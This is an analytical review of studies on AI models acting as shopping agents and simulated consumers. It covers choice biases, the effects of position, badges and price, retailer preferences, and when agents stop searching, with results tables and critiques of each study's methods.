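They also tested defaults (options that apply unless the chooser changes them) on 600 people and their twins. One scenario, about organ donation, used the exact text of a famous 2003 study. The other, about green energy, used a published scenario with new company names. The table shows the estimated effects in log-odds. A positive number means choices moved in the direction the earlier literature predicts.

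| Test | Text | People | GPT-4.1 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | New | 0.18 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Compromise | New | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.54 |
| Default, organ donation | Original | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.92 |
| Default, green energy | Slightly altered | 0.50 | 0.14 (not significant) |

People and twins differed in all four tests. The decoy effect in people was modest, roughly enough to move an even split to 59%. People showed no compromise effect on average, but those who took longer to choose did, so the effect doesn't seem to be simple carelessness.

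Peng and colleagues describe the twins as "hyper-rational", partly because they showed neither effect, but the twins already chose the target so often that neither effect could have raised its share much. Overall, their odds of choosing it were about 17 times those of people. At that ratio, if half of people chose a product, about 94% of the twins would. This also makes the negative result for the compromise test less surprising, since an added option can take share from a very popular one without violating regularity. A better test would use pairs of products that the twins chose equally often.

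### Sticking with the current arrangement

Status quo bias is a tendency to favour an option because it is already in place. In an experiment published in 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to divide a road-safety budget between cars and highways. The options were 70/30, 60/40, 50/50 and 30/70. People were more likely to choose a split if the question presented it as the current one.

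Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, repeated this with five models. They created 24 simulated respondents by pairing each of 12 opinions about road safety with owning or not owning a car. Every respondent faced all four versions of the question. A person would soon notice what was changing, but a model has no memory of earlier versions unless the researcher supplies them.

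All five models favoured the status quo across nearly 7,000 choices. Suppose a respondent would otherwise choose each split 25% of the time. The researchers' estimates imply that calling one of them the status quo would raise its share to about:

- 46% for GPT-4
- 45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet
- 42% for DeepSeek
- 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- 31% for GPT-4o

The newer OpenAI model was less biased than the older one, and the same was true of the two Anthropic models. That is encouraging, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and all five models are now old.

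*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) compared models directly with 1,100 people. A chatbot gave each person one of three decisions adapted from the 1988 paper, about the road budget, two teaching jobs or two investments. Some people first had a simple conversation about their preferences, and others had one that required arithmetic and memory. The harder conversation did not significantly change their bias.

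After the simple conversation, 14% of people chose the 60/40 budget when 50/50 was the status quo, 23% when neither was, and 51% when 60/40 was. The corresponding shares for the more prestigious college were 53%, 55% and 70%. The researchers then had GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and smaller versions of both predict each person's decision from their demographic details and conversation. For all six combinations of decision and conversation, GPT-4.1 matched people on whether a significant effect was present when the prompts didn't mention bias.

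However, the effect sizes behind that result seem to measure the wrong thing. Pilli and Nallur use Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two shares and runs from 0 to about 3.14. For the budget decision after the simple conversation, they report 0.79 for people. The gap between 14% and 51% would be 0.83, whereas 0.79 matches the gap between the 51% who kept 60/40 when it was the status quo and the 86% who kept 50/50 when that was the status quo. Their other five figures for people follow the same pattern.

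On that measure, someone who always kept the status quo would score 0, and someone who always chose the same option, whatever the status quo, would get the maximum. GPT-4.1 scored 2.78 on the job decision, compared with 0.46 for people. Pilli and Nallur count this as bias. If they calculated GPT-4.1's score the same way as the human figures, the model picked the same college almost every time, regardless of the status quo. The same problem may explain why they report no bias in people's investment decisions, even though the printed shares imply a large bias unless a label is wrong. Their study is therefore good evidence that people favour the status quo when they talk to a chatbot, but it doesn't establish that the models do.

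### Gains, losses and shopping occasions

Describing the same amounts as gains or as losses can also change people's choices. In the standard account, people avoid risk when they have a moderate or high chance of a gain, and take risks when they have a moderate or high chance of a loss. The pattern reverses when the chances are small. Economists have usually attributed this to people's attitudes to risk and loss.

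The economist Ryan Oprea tested another explanation. Participants valued a set of 100 boxes, some containing $25 and the rest empty. They would receive either the contents of one random box or the average of all 100, depending on the condition. If ten boxes contained $25, the average was exactly $2.50, with no risk. A loss version used −$25. People's valuations showed the same pattern in both conditions, which suggests that much of it comes from the difficulty of the calculation. Critics replied that participants had misread the riskless version as a lottery.

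Horton and colleagues ran an extended version on five models, telling some simulated participants that they were very bad at maths and others that they were mathematical geniuses. They report suggestive support for Oprea's explanation. If Oprea is right, a model that can reliably work out the average should be much less likely to value gains and losses inconsistently.

Models' choices can also change when wording presents a purchase as pleasurable rather than practical. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. The prompts presented the purchase either as pleasurable, such as a treat after a small reward, or as practical, such as an ordinary purchase with no special reason. Every model chose the premium version more often when the purchase was presented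 as pleasurable, and the average model was more than twice as likely to do so.

Much of this may be models following the user's wishes. For example, one of the practical prompts described a routine replacement "without overpaying", which is a good reason to choose the cheaper knife. The cleanest test of irrationality varied whether the shopper paid with a gift card or from a checking account, since the shopper kept any unspent balance either way. The gift card still made premium choices 36% more common, the smallest effect of the five types of wording. Some of that effect could be rational, because a gift card that works in only one shop is worth a little less than cash.

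Earlier messages also affected the choices. When the researchers asked eight other shopping questions before a neutral one, changing all eight from practical to pleasurable purchases raised the share of premium choices from 49% to 74%. An agent that has just helped someone choose birthday presents might therefore recommend more expensive dish soap.

More capable models weren't reliably less sensitive to wording. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, but the two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering didn't reduce the effect and significantly increased it in two of the four. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, shifted more on average than the largest Qwen 3 model. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may be inferring what the user wants, which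 would explain why the most advanced ones respond the most.

### Why would a model share a human bias?

A model might learn a bias from ordinary human text, in which people often explain that they bought the middle option to be safe. That bias could affect any shopping agent. The model might instead reproduce a published result, which would matter mainly when a question resembles an experiment from the literature. Or it might show the bias because the prompt asks it to act like a person, which would matter mainly for simulated consumers.

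The default tests give the best evidence that the twins were recalling published findings. When the question made organ donation the default, 88% of twins chose to be donors, compared with 61% of the people they imitated. The twins showed the famous default effect here even though the people didn't. In the altered energy scenario, people showed a significant default effect and the twins didn't. This isn't conclusive, because the scenarios differ in more than how well known they are. Running one scenario in both its original and altered forms would separate the effect of recall from those other differences.

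Horton and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 was recalling the results of another classic experiment, in which 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. They gave GPT-4 various political outlooks, translated the question into ten languages and wrote 20 variations on it. GPT-4 generally remained more tolerant of the price rise when given a right-leaning outlook. That rules out word-for-word recall, but not recall of the general finding, since at least one variation is recognizably the same question: a bakery raises the price of bread from $15 to $20 before a holiday.

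Models don't necessarily reproduce the results of experiments described in their training data, either. Horton and colleagues also had models divide money between two players in games from a well-known 2002 paper, which was almost certainly in the training data. Without a persona, the models chose quite differently from the original participants.

Role-play can't explain the hiring results, because those prompts asked for a fair recruiter who evaluates candidates systematically. Telling a model to be human doesn't always produce a bias either, since the twins' prompt mentioned human biases and they still showed no decoy effect. But when Pilli and Nallur gave GPT-4.1 a stronger instruction, to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", its score on the investment decision went from 0.15 or less to about 2.77. Whatever that score measures, the instruction greatly changed the model's choices,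 so a bias that appears only under such a prompt is weak evidence of how the model would shop.

Some sensitivity to extra options may not be copied from people. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small Qwen model that was given all the options in a single prompt. Adding one option typically changed the odds between the other two by a factor of two or three. The odds hardly changed with a model that scored each option separately. Anything in a prompt can affect how a language model processes the rest of it, so we should expect an added option to have some effect on the choice between the others.

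Even when a model makes the same choices as people, it may not make them in the same way. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that thinking of a purchase as a pleasure makes people care less about price and more about quality. They measured both changes in ten of their models by varying the premium version's price and description. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both. A retailer whose model matches people's choices but not how they weigh price and quality could correctly predict that calling a purchase a treat will sell more of the premium version, but misjudge how many of those sales a higher price would lose.

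## How do models weigh price, ratings, endorsements and place on the page?

The decoy and default experiments changed one feature of a choice at a time. On a shop page many features differ at once, so a model has to trade them off, such as a slightly better rating against a price $10 higher, or a "top pick" badge against a thousand extra reviews. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured these trade-offs in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by building a simulated shop called ACES and having models buy from it thousands of times.

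### A shop with eight products

The team came from Columbia, Yale and a company called MyCustomAI. They stocked the shop with real products from Amazon in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. Each page shows eight products from one category in two rows of four, with their prices, average ratings and review counts. The model sees a screenshot of the page, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart.

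The request is deliberately vague. For example, the user asks for a good mousepad, says they have no particular requirements, and tells the model to judge what would suit a typical person.

In the main experiment, the researchers shuffled the products for every trial and randomly varied almost everything else. They multiplied each price by a random factor, so about two-thirds of prices were between 26% below and 35% above the original. A product rated 4.5 could get any rating from 4.1 to 4.9. Between one and four products got a "Sponsored" label, one of the others got an "Overall Pick" badge, and another got a warning that only a few remained. Badges and positions therefore had no connection with quality, so if products sold better with a badge or in the top row, the badge or the row was the cause.

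ACES leaves out much of real shopping. The model can't read reviews, scroll to a second page or go back and forth between products, and it has no information about the user. The main results are for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all from 2025 and several generations old. The researchers turned off the extended reasoning that some of these models offer, because it makes shoppers wait.

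### When one product is plainly better

Before measuring trade-offs, Allouah and colleagues ran dominance tests. They showed each model eight products that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a rating 0.1 higher. The table gives the share of trials in which each model failed to choose the better product. A model that chose at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Model | 1% cheaper | 5% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating 0.1 higher |
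|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 36.8% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models usually did better, and the newest from each company almost never missed a 5% discount. But Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher-rated product four times as often as its predecessor. Missing a 1% discount on a $10 tube of toothpaste costs a user only 10 cents, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 10% discount about a third of the time, which would be a serious fault in a model buying a washing machine.

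In another version, all eight prices differed at random. When the typical spread was 30 cents, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product 12.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 8.3% of the time. When the typical spread was 20% of the average price, these rates fell to 0.8% and 4.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed less than 1% of the time with the small spread and never with the large one.

The models' explanations suggest several reasons for the failures. Sometimes a model described all the products as identical, apparently because it had misread the screenshot. Sometimes it identified the cheapest product but bought another without giving a reason. In other cases it dismissed the better offer, for example by calling the low price a display error or stating a preference for the "standard" price. A price only 1% lower doesn't justify suspicion, although an unusually low one can.

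A more recent experiment, reported in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), found a similar divide between large and small models. When two identical products differed in price by 10%, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet each chose the more expensive one 1% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude Haiku and 35% for GPT-4o mini. A company that uses a small model to save money might therefore cause some of its users to overpay, even when the choice is easy.

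### What is a badge worth?

Most real choices have no dominant option. To find out how models trade one feature against another, Allouah and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices from a list. It gives each product a score:

score = position + badge + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(reviews) + the product's own appeal

The last term captures whatever stays the same from trial to trial, such as the brand. The formula turns scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total for all eight products. The researchers then used almost 4,000 trials per model to find the coefficients that best fit the models' choices.

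The "Overall Pick" badge, for example, has a coefficient of 1.060 for Claude Sonnet 4. The badge adds that amount to a product's score, which multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by e^1.060, or 2.89. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The badge raises those odds to 0.321, which is a probability of 0.321/1.321, or 24.3%.

The badge's coefficient, 1.060, can also be expressed as a price increase. Claude's price coefficient is −1.623, so multiplying a price by f adds −1.623 × ln(f) to the score. This cancels the badge's effect when ln(f) = 1.060/1.623 ≈ 0.653, or f ≈ 1.92. A seller who gains the badge could therefore charge about 92% more and sell as often as before. The table gives this price equivalent for the badge and three other advantages.

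| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

All three models were more likely to choose products with lower prices, better ratings and more reviews, and slightly less likely to choose products labeled "Sponsored". But the size of these effects varied widely between models. If a product had a 10% chance of being chosen, raising its rating by 0.1 increased that chance to 15.4% with Claude, 16.0% with Gemini and 20.3% with GPT-4.1.

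The models were more similar in their sensitivity to price. The price coefficient was −1.6 for Claude and GPT-4.1 and −2.2 for Gemini. For a product with a small market share, this coefficient is roughly the price elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. A 10% price rise would reduce such a product's sales by about 14% with Claude and GPT-4.1 and 19% with Gemini.

All three models were more likely to choose products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, with a coefficient of 1.122 relative to the fourth. (The team's slides give 1.222, but two tables in the paper give 1.122.) Claude favoured the two middle columns and was less likely to choose from the first. Gemini favoured the third and fourth.

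If the eight products differed only in position, a model that ignored position would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product 37% of the time and the product in its least-chosen position 4% of the time. Claude would most often choose the second product in the top row, at 27%, and least often the one at the bottom left, at 3%. Gemini's range would be narrower, from 20% down to 6%. Moving a product to the top left would raise its chances much more with GPT-4.1 than with the other two models.

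These price equivalents don't apply to every choice. If Claude's price coefficient held everywhere, a product that was 10% cheaper than seven identical rivals would be chosen about 14% of the time, hardly more than chance. But in the dominance test, Claude chose it every time. The coefficients come from pages of different products, where it is less clear which one is best, so position can have more effect on the choice.

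*A Cue's Hidden Price* supports this reading. When two products differed only in price, appearing first was worth at most 3.2% of the price to the price-sensitive models, 14% to GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% to two small models that mostly ignored price. Across all 14,976 trials, many of which included persuasive cues, models chose the first option 56.3% of the time, rising to about 65% when the cues were weak. So the top row seems to have made Claude willing to pay much more for a different stapler, but probably not double for the same one.

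### Different instructions, formats and versions

Allouah and colleagues told the models not to be influenced by position, but most of the top-row effect remained. Claude's top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039 and GPT-4.1's from 1.076 to 0.977. The researchers describe both changes as statistically insignificant, though Claude's drop is about three times its standard error. Gemini's coefficient fell further, from 0.659 to 0.420.

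Adding one more sentence, "The user is price sensitive", had a much larger effect. Claude's price coefficient went from −1.7 to −5.6, Gemini's from −2.0 to −6.6 and GPT-4.1's from −1.6 to −9.2. With the new coefficients, a 10% price cut raises a product's odds by 81% for Claude, 101% for Gemini and 165% for GPT-4.1. The "Overall Pick" badge lost nearly all its influence.

Position still mattered, but much less relative to price. Dividing the new top-row coefficients by the new price coefficients shows that a top-row spot was equivalent to a price difference of about 11% for Claude and 7% for GPT-4.1, compared with roughly 100% for both under the original request. Gemini now slightly preferred the bottom row. Telling a shopping agent what you care about therefore seems to protect you from position effects better than telling it to ignore position.

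To test whether the position effects came from reading screenshots, the researchers gave the models the same information as a numbered text list, a format that a shop might send directly to an agent. Claude's odds of choosing a product were 7.5 times higher in first place than in eighth, and GPT-4.1's were 2.9 times higher. Gemini favoured third place, which doubled the odds. The "Overall Pick" badge had an even stronger effect than in the screenshots, raising a 10% chance of being chosen to 56% for GPT-4.1, 58% for Claude and 73% for Gemini.

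The text experiment also changed when the models explained their choices, which may have increased these effects. They had to explain their reasoning before choosing from the screenshots, but when choosing from the list they had to give the product's number first, so the explanation couldn't inform the choice. The results show that position effects don't depend on images, but we can't tell from this comparison whether text makes them stronger. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, adding images made the models choose almost entirely by position.

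Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release during the study, so the researchers tested both versions in the same shop. The most popular brands of office lamp and toilet paper changed. A Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, although neither the watch nor its competitors had changed. The preview was slightly less likely to choose products in the top row (coefficient −0.071), while the final release was more likely to choose them (0.586).

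A model's choices may change even when its name doesn't, so an audit of a shopping agent can go out of date within weeks. The team ran the main experiment in August 2025, which produced the figures in the table above, and again in late September. Results for Claude and GPT-4.1 barely changed between the two runs, but Gemini's top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 to 0.659. In price terms, the value of a place in the top row rose from 17% to about 40%.

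A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, from the same team, features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The models still differed in how a product's position affected their choices, still preferred cheap and well-reviewed products, and still responded strongly to the shop's endorsement. The poster doesn't report how large the effects were, so it is unclear whether position affected these models less than the earlier ones.

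### Mistakes and reasonable guesses

Real shops often put popular or relevant products near the top, so a model could reasonably treat a high position as a sign of quality. That might justify choosing from the top row more often. It doesn't explain why Claude chose products in the first column less often or why Gemini chose those in the third more often, because ordinary rankings don't put better products in later columns. When the request included an instruction to disregard position, the models had no reason to keep using it, so the position effects that remained were errors.

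How much the errors matter depends on what the user loses. If two staplers are equally good, the user loses nothing when the model picks the one on the left, although the choice decides which seller gets the sale. If the models use position mainly to settle close calls, as the dominance tests suggest, most users would lose little on each purchase. The loss could still be large when products are hard to compare, since a model may pick a $60 lamp in the top row when a $35 lamp below it would have done just as well.

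Trusting the "Overall Pick" badge is easier to justify, because a real badge can be evidence of quality and the models could not tell that the researchers had assigned this one at random. A model with no information about the user might sensibly follow the shop's recommendation, and it makes sense to rely on the badge less once the user is known to care about price. But Claude and GPT-4.1 went from paying a large premium for the badge to paying almost nothing. If the badge is evidence of quality, a price-sensitive user should usually still be willing to pay a little more for it.

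Ratings and reviews are evidence about quality too, so all three models were right to give them weight. It is harder to say how much a rating is worth. GPT-4.1's coefficients imply that it would pay about $33 for a lamp rated 4.6 if a similar one rated 4.5 cost $20. That seems like a lot for a typical person, but some shoppers would do it. However, all three models were buying for the same imaginary person, and their choices put the value of that extra 0.1 at 28%, 35% and 67% of the price, so they can't all have matched that person's tastes.

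### Do people do the same?

Allouah and colleagues didn't run ACES on people, so their study can't show whether models weigh these features better or worse than human shoppers. They point out that the models' price elasticities are broadly similar to published estimates for people choosing between brands. Earlier research found that people are more likely to look at and buy products ranked higher, and that badges can increase clicks and purchases. So people respond to these features in the same direction as the models, but the experiments are too different to compare the sizes of the effects. The models also differed so much from one another that most of them must differ from people too.

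In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) more directly compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five language models to data from human shoppers. Unlike the models in ACES, these agents could choose which listings to inspect, and the researchers varied how much the agents reasoned.

Both people and models were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but the effect was smaller for the models. Unlike people, the models inspected listings in the middle of the page least often, which resembles their tendency to neglect the middle of a long text.

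Position affected the final choice mainly when the models did little reasoning. More reasoning reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. If this holds generally, ACES probably overstates position effects for agents that reason at length before buying. Position could also affect two shopping agents built on the same model differently if one company pays for more reasoning than the other.

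*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also compared people with models. In one condition, each participant chose independently from a list in random order. Most models showed little position bias, and people showed more. The random order makes this a cleaner comparison than one based on real shop records, where the best products may already be at the top. Together with Wadi and Ma's results, it suggests that position influences the average model less than the average person.

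Some cases are far from that average. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested how models recommend hotels from a list of five. Overall, models were 2.1 percentage points less likely to recommend a hotel in second place than the same hotel in first place, and 3.7 points less likely to recommend it in fifth. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. The same model had almost perfect scores in the ACES dominance tests, so a model can be very good at spotting the best offer and still rely heavily on position when no offer is clearly best.

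Newer models can have strong position effects too, and models from different companies can still lean in opposite directions. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between software tools, a task similar to shopping. When both descriptions were neutral, GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first tool by 94 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second by 59. These choices may have done no harm, since there was little to separate the tools.

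A developer can cancel out much of the effect of a product's position by showing the model the same products in several orders and combining the answers. This takes more computation than a single choice. A person can't easily do the same because they would remember the page.

### Favourite retailers

Agents that search the whole web also have to choose between shops. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested whether 12 models favour particular websites. The models received 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers, searched the web, and selected from up to ten results at a time, each with a title, some text and a web address.

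One shop might do better because it sells better products. To allow for this, the researchers broke each request into requirements, such as a colour or a maximum price. A separate language model, which couldn't see the name of the website, judged which requirements each result met. The researchers compared results from different websites that met exactly the same requirements. They also rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position, and compared two results only when both had appeared in the same position.

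The researchers calculated a preference score for each website from these comparisons. A score of +10 means the model would select results from that website 10 percentage points more often than results from an average one. Every model favoured some websites in all three domains. All 12 preferred Walmart, with scores from +11 to +25, but only two preferred Target, another large general retailer. Amazon's scores ranged from −6 with GPT-5.4-nano to +27 with Llama 4 Maverick.

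A model's preference for certain websites could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. The model chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favored website and the better result came from a disfavored one. This fell to 2% when the websites were swapped, and was 19% when both websites were neutral. These figures are medians across models and all three domains, so they aren't specific to shopping.

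This doesn't prove that the website names were responsible, because results that meet the same requirements can still differ in other ways, such as how clearly the listing is written. The researchers therefore kept the title and text of each result the same and changed only the website it appeared to come from. In every domain, every model favored a result more when it carried a preferred website's name. Hiding the names also weakened the preferences but didn't remove them completely.

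A preference for certain shops can be rational. A retailer's name can tell a shopper something about delivery, returns and the risk of a fake, and many people would pay more to buy from a shop they trust. Song and colleagues found that the models' preferences weakened when they supplied information missing from the results, which suggests that the models were partly using the website's name to fill the gaps. That is reasonable, but a model fails a user who asks for a waterproof jacket if it buys one that isn't waterproof because it comes from a favoured shop.

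The researchers also showed how a model could learn such a preference. They trained models on pairs of better and worse results in which the better result came from one website more often than from another, and the models learned to prefer the first website. Balancing the pairs reduced an existing preference, so developers have a way to correct it.

Unlike the failures in the dominance tests, this problem doesn't seem to be going away as models improve. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones. Models from the same company can also favor different shops. GPT-5.4-nano scored −18 for eBay, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored +23, so the same user could get quite different offers depending on which OpenAI model did the shopping.

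## Do models search enough to find the best offer?

The models in ACES could see all eight products at once. On the open web, an agent has to find the offers first, and a shop it hasn't checked may be cheaper. A model that compares prices perfectly can still overpay if it stops searching too soon.

### When to stop looking

Suppose a shopper has found a kettle for $40 and believes that one in five other shops sells it for $30. Checking a shop costs $1 in time and effort. One more check has a 20% chance of saving $10, so it saves $2 on average, which is more than it costs. If it fails, the next check is worth just as much, so the shopper should keep checking until the $30 kettle turns up. That takes five checks on average, or $5 of effort for a $10 saving. If each check cost $3, the shopper should buy the $40 kettle without searching further.

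This assumes that there are plenty of shops and that the shopper's one-in-five figure is right. After ten fruitless checks, a sensible shopper would start to doubt that figure.

In general, a shopper should keep looking while the expected saving from one more check exceeds its cost. When prices can fall anywhere in a range, this rule gives a cut-off price. Suppose kettle prices are equally likely to fall anywhere between $30 and $50, and the best price so far is z. The next shop's price is lower than z with probability (z − 30)/20, and when it is lower, the average saving is (z − 30)/2. The expected saving is therefore (z − 30)²/40. If a check costs $1, the expected saving equals that cost when z is about $36.32, so the shopper should take the first price below that. If a check costs only 10 cents, the cut-off falls to $32, and the average number of shops visited rises from about three to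 ten.

Simon's house seller also had a cut-off, and here the right cut-off depends on how much time and effort looking takes. An agent that can read a page in seconds should usually look further than a person would, but its searches still use computing power and time, and its questions take up the user's attention. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that agents pay small sums for verified product information. It applies the same rule, so an agent should stop when the next fact is worth less than its price or too little to justify bothering a human.

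Some recent models don't search much. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), agents fill a basket within a budget and can use coupons. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.9 searches per task when it reasoned first and 2.4 when it didn't. Reasoning didn't increase searching in the other two models tested both ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, averaged 3.3 searches with reasoning and 3.8 without. These are small numbers for a whole basket, but one search can return many products, and we can't tell from the count whether another search would have been worthwhile.

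### Charging models for information

Wadi and Ma used a simulated shop called Tool-Lab to test how models respond to search costs. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately. The goal was either clearly stated as finding the lowest price per weight or worded more vaguely, and each request was either free or cost a simulated $10. The table shows how often, on average, the eight models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price.

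| Goal | Free information | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and information was expensive, the models often didn't look up the package weight. They also skipped the cents in the price, which Tool-Lab stored separately from the dollars. That separation is artificial, so the researchers repeated part of the test with the whole price in one field. Models could still fail to look up the weight.

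Stopping early was probably right if the charge was real, even though the 29% looks bad. Comparing two coffees by unit price takes two prices and two weights, which would cost $40 at $10 each. That is more than the price of most bags of coffee, so no plausible saving could justify it. Skipping the cents was certainly sensible, since they can't change a price by more than 99 cents.

Paying to see the prices but not the weights is harder to defend. A 250 g bag at $8 costs $32 per kilogram, while a 500 g bag at $12 costs $24, so a model with only the prices could easily pick the worse deal. Still, a user with a vague goal might care about the total bill as well as the unit price, and the price alone would then be useful.

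The 83% has the opposite problem. Taken literally, it means the models spent tens of dollars to save a few. But the user had asked for the lowest unit price, so the models were at least following instructions. The clearest errors came when the goal was explicit and information was free. The models still missed the best unit price in 6% of those sessions.

A $10 charge is too high to test whether models stop searching at the right point. Charges of 10 or 50 cents, close to what the information is worth, would be a better test. Commercial assistants don't charge $10 a look, so the free conditions are closer to ordinary use. The experiment does show that a clear goal makes models much less likely to give up on finding the best price. The charge lowered their success rate by 60 percentage points with the vague goal and by 11 with the explicit one.

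### More restaurants, worse meals

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly from Microsoft, studied search in a simulated market where each customer had an AI assistant and each business had an AI agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and contractors in another. For example, a customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searched a directory, messaged restaurants to ask what they offered, received order proposals and paid for one.

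The researchers told each assistant to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price, and gave it the average total price of the items. They valued a suitable purchase at twice that average and an unsuitable one at nothing. If the average was $20, a suitable meal for $18 left the customer $22 better off, whereas a $15 meal without the required outdoor seating left them $15 worse off. Checking the seating therefore mattered far more than saving a dollar or two.

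When the researchers gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did better than choosing at random among businesses that met every requirement, so price must have had some influence on their choices. The assistants did worse when they had to write their own queries and page through the results, but the leading models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, regardless of amenities.

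Longer lists made the results worse. In the larger restaurant market, going from 3 search results to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by:

- 4.3% with GPT-4o
- 44% with GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning
- 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4

Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they saw, no matter how many there were. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that explored more didn't get better results.

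The stopping rule doesn't justify these losses, because a shopper who sees 100 results can ignore the last 97 and do just as well as before, provided the first three are the same. Searching further also carried no penalty, since the researchers subtracted only the purchase price from the customer's gain, and nothing for time or messages. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable restaurants, which filled their prompts with irrelevant information and brought in poor proposals early. Poor early proposals would especially harm a model that tends to accept the first one it receives.

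All the models favored the first proposal, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepting the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the most balanced result, with contractors, accepting the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The order of the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in different places on the list, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often.

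It isn't clear how much this habit harmed customers, because Bansal and colleagues don't say whether the competing proposals differed in price or suitability. If they were equally good, taking the first one did no harm. An assistant with information on the average price can also recognize a good first offer and stop there. The habit harms customers when a better offer is likely to follow, which may partly explain what went wrong with the longer lists. Either way, it affects sellers, because a restaurant could win more orders by answering faster than by cutting its prices.

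These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5's 44% loss might have been smaller with more reasoning. Current models may not lose as much.

### Visa's televisions and laptops

An agent can also search by asking the user questions. Visa tested this in its November 2026 benchmark, in which models shopped for products such as televisions, laptops and personal care appliances. The customer was also an AI agent, which held back some of its requirements (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). In one television challenge, the customer mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended but didn't volunteer a budget or the need to play games and show family videos in a particular format.

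A model passed a run only if it uncovered every requirement and made the right decision. Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse had the highest pass rates, at 82% each, followed by a Claude agent at 76%. An OpenAI agent came sixth at 64%. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of runs on average, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. The gap is partly due to the scoring, since a model couldn't pass without uncovering every requirement.

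The model still made a purchase in 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs. Those purchases weren't necessarily the wrong television, because a run also failed if the model bought a suitable one without asking about every requirement. The failure rate is therefore higher than the share of customers who would have been disappointed. The scoring also leaves out part of the stopping rule, which is that some details may not be worth another question. For example, a customer buying a hair dryer might prefer a small risk of the wrong plug colour to a tenth message.

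The models were also inconsistent. Each one attempted every challenge three times, and passed all three times in 34.2% of cases. That figure would be about 19% if every attempt had the same independent 57.2% chance of passing, and 57.2% if each model always passed or always failed a given challenge. So the models could handle some challenges fairly reliably, but a single success was weak evidence that a model would succeed again.

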